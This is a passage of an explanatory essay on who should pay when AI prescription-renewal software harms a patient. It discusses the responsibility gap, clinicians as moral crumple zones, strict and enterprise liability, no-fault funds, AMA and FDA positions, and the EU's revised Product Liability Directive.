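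The patient would bear more responsibility if the company had told him that his kidney results were out of date and offered him a free appointment, and he had declined. Even then, he might reasonably have assumed that a service licensed to renew apixaban would refuse if an up-to-date test were important. He also lacked the knowledge to second-guess the software, which could have refused the renewal.

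If the software had asked about painkillers and the patient had knowingly denied taking any, much of the fault would be his, and in Utah he would recover nothing if his share reached half. Doctronic's terms can also require a patient who knowingly gives false information to cover the company's losses. Forgetting is a much weaker reason to blame the patient, because a company that relies on interviews with 81-year-olds can expect them to forget things.

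### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. He reasoned that people are responsible for an act only if they controlled it and could foresee its possible effects. A developer trains a language model but does not choose each of its answers, and often can't predict them. The doctor whose name is on the renewal had no control over it. If the patient did nothing wrong either, nobody meets both conditions.

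But the argument covers only the final act, and people made many decisions before it. They put apixaban on the formulary, decided not to require a recent kidney test and chose a 90-day supply. They controlled those choices, and they could foresee that an anticoagulant might cause a bleed, even if they couldn't foresee this patient's. After Utah published its proposed safeguards in May 2026, a company could hardly claim that the danger surprised it.

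A gap in responsibility is more plausible when the error is strange. Suppose an update to another company's language model makes the prescribing software misread one unusual style of pharmacy label, and careful testing did not catch the error. It may then be wrong to blame anyone. The injured patient still needs money for his care, but the law can make a company pay without finding it blameworthy, as it already does in some product liability cases.

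### Blame without control

The opposite danger is that a human takes the blame for a decision the software effectively made. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had been looking at a phone and was at fault, but Uber had switched off the car's automatic emergency braking and relied on one person to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving.

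A clinician approving finished orders has a similar job, and experiments on automation bias show that trained doctors often follow wrong advice. Whether it is fair to blame the clinician depends on whether they had the patient's information, enough time to read it and the power to stop the order. A clinician who ignored a clear warning about naproxen had all three. One who couldn't see the kidney results and had hundreds of renewals to finish by lunchtime had only the power to stop the order, so most of the blame belongs to whoever set up the queue.

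Doctronic's revised terms increase this risk for its doctors. Renewals go out under a named physician "whether or not that physician reviews an individual renewal". The patient can therefore sue somebody who has a recognised duty of care. But if a doctor's name appeared on 20,000 renewals a year and one in 5,000 led to a claim, the doctor would face four claims a year over patients they had never heard of. Utah has promised not to discipline doctors merely for lending their names, but that promise does not bind other states. Insurers must also report malpractice payments made on a doctor's behalf to a national database that hospitals consult.

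### Making somebody pay

Strict liability would make the developer pay for harm from a defective system even if it had been careful. The developer is well placed to fix the defect and can spread the cost over all its customers. Suppose one apixaban renewal in 50,000 causes a bleed with damages of $500,000. The expected cost is $10 a renewal, more than Doctronic's $4 fee. A company that had to pay it would quickly raise the price, drop the drug or start requiring blood tests. But American law usually requires a patient who claims a design was defective to show that a safer one was feasible, which comes close to proving negligence. Under a stricter rule, software that was safer than a doctor could still cost more to insure, because doctors pay only for negligent harm, and patients might stay with the more dangerous option.

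Enterprise liability would make one organisation legally responsible for everything done under its name, so the patient would not have to work out whether the reviewer, the software or the pharmacy connection had failed. The US already does something similar at its veterans' hospitals, where an injured patient sues the government instead of the doctor. Enterprise liability deals well with the crumple-zone problem and gives the organisation a reason to staff its review queue properly. It works less well when the organisation is a small clinic that can't inspect the software it rents.

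Neither rule helps the patient if the company has no money, which is an argument for making insurance compulsory. Doctronic reports that it already carries malpractice cover for its renewal programme. Insurers may also demand safety data that a regulator hasn't asked for. But a liability policy pays only when somebody is legally liable, so the patient would still have to prove liability. A no-fault fund would remove that burden. The US compensates people injured by certain vaccines from a small tax on each dose, and a levy on automated renewals could work the same way. The fund would still have to separate bleeds caused by a wrong renewal from those that apixaban can cause even when it is correctly renewed.

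Licensing software somewhat as states license nurse practitioners would help settle what standard to apply. Nurse practitioners qualify through training and an examination, work within a defined scope (in some states under a doctor's supervision), and can lose their licence. Courts can compare their care with that of a competent colleague. A licensed renewal system could also have a written scope, such as a rule against renewing apixaban without a creatinine result from the past six months, and breaking that rule would be strong evidence of fault. Software has no career to lose, so the duties and penalties would have to fall on the company. Suspending the software could also leave thousands of people without a renewal on the same day, whereas suspending one nurse practitioner affects one practice.

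### What doctors and developers want

Hospitals' and doctors' groups told the FDA in October 2026 that technology companies should be held responsible, Vaidya reports. Hospitals also say that flaws are hard to find because many systems are a "black box." In an earlier round of comments, many hospitals said they lacked the resources to monitor AI, according to MedTech Dive.

The AMA has since set out a liability framework that divides responsibility among doctors, developers and health organisations. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the framework targets indemnification clauses, which can make a customer cover the vendor's losses. In November the AMA called for laws to shield doctors from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance, and hospitals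 or insurers to be held responsible for harm from products they force doctors to use.

Protecting doctors who can't refuse a tool is easy to defend, since they have little control over it. A general shield for doctors who use a tool as intended is riskier. If a renewal system is designed for a doctor to approve each order, a doctor who approves orders without reading them might still claim the protection. And in a state where each party pays only its own share of the damages, shielding the doctor could leave the patient without full compensation unless the law assigns the doctor's share to someone else.

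Bettelheim reports that AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current methods for evaluating these products and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. These requests concern regulation more than compensation, since the FDA can order a company to monitor its product but does not award damages to injured patients.

The FDA's decisions can affect harmed patients' legal claims. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled that patients generally cannot use state law to impose safety requirements beyond the federal ones on devices with full FDA approval. Clearance, the more common route to market, gives companies much less protection. If prescribing software won full approval, patients might find it harder to sue the developer.

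### The EU's revised directive

The European Union has answered some of these questions in its revised Product Liability Directive, which expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable for injury from a defective product even without proof that it was negligent, and it can't limit that liability in its contract with the patient. It is also responsible for later updates under its control.

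The directive also makes proof easier. If the patient shows that his claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. When technical complexity makes a defect or causation excessively difficult to prove, the court can also presume it if the patient shows that it is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

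For the man on apixaban, the most useful difference may be the rule on shared fault. A doctor's failure to catch the error does not reduce the developer's liability to the patient, though the patient's own fault can. The developer pays the patient and can then seek to recover the money from the doctor under national law.

He would still have to deal with the possibility that a correct dose would have caused the same bleed. The developer could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence would do little for a company that forgot to ask about naproxen, but it could protect one whose language model failed in a way nobody had seen before. National law still governs claims that the doctor was negligent, because the EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in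 2025.
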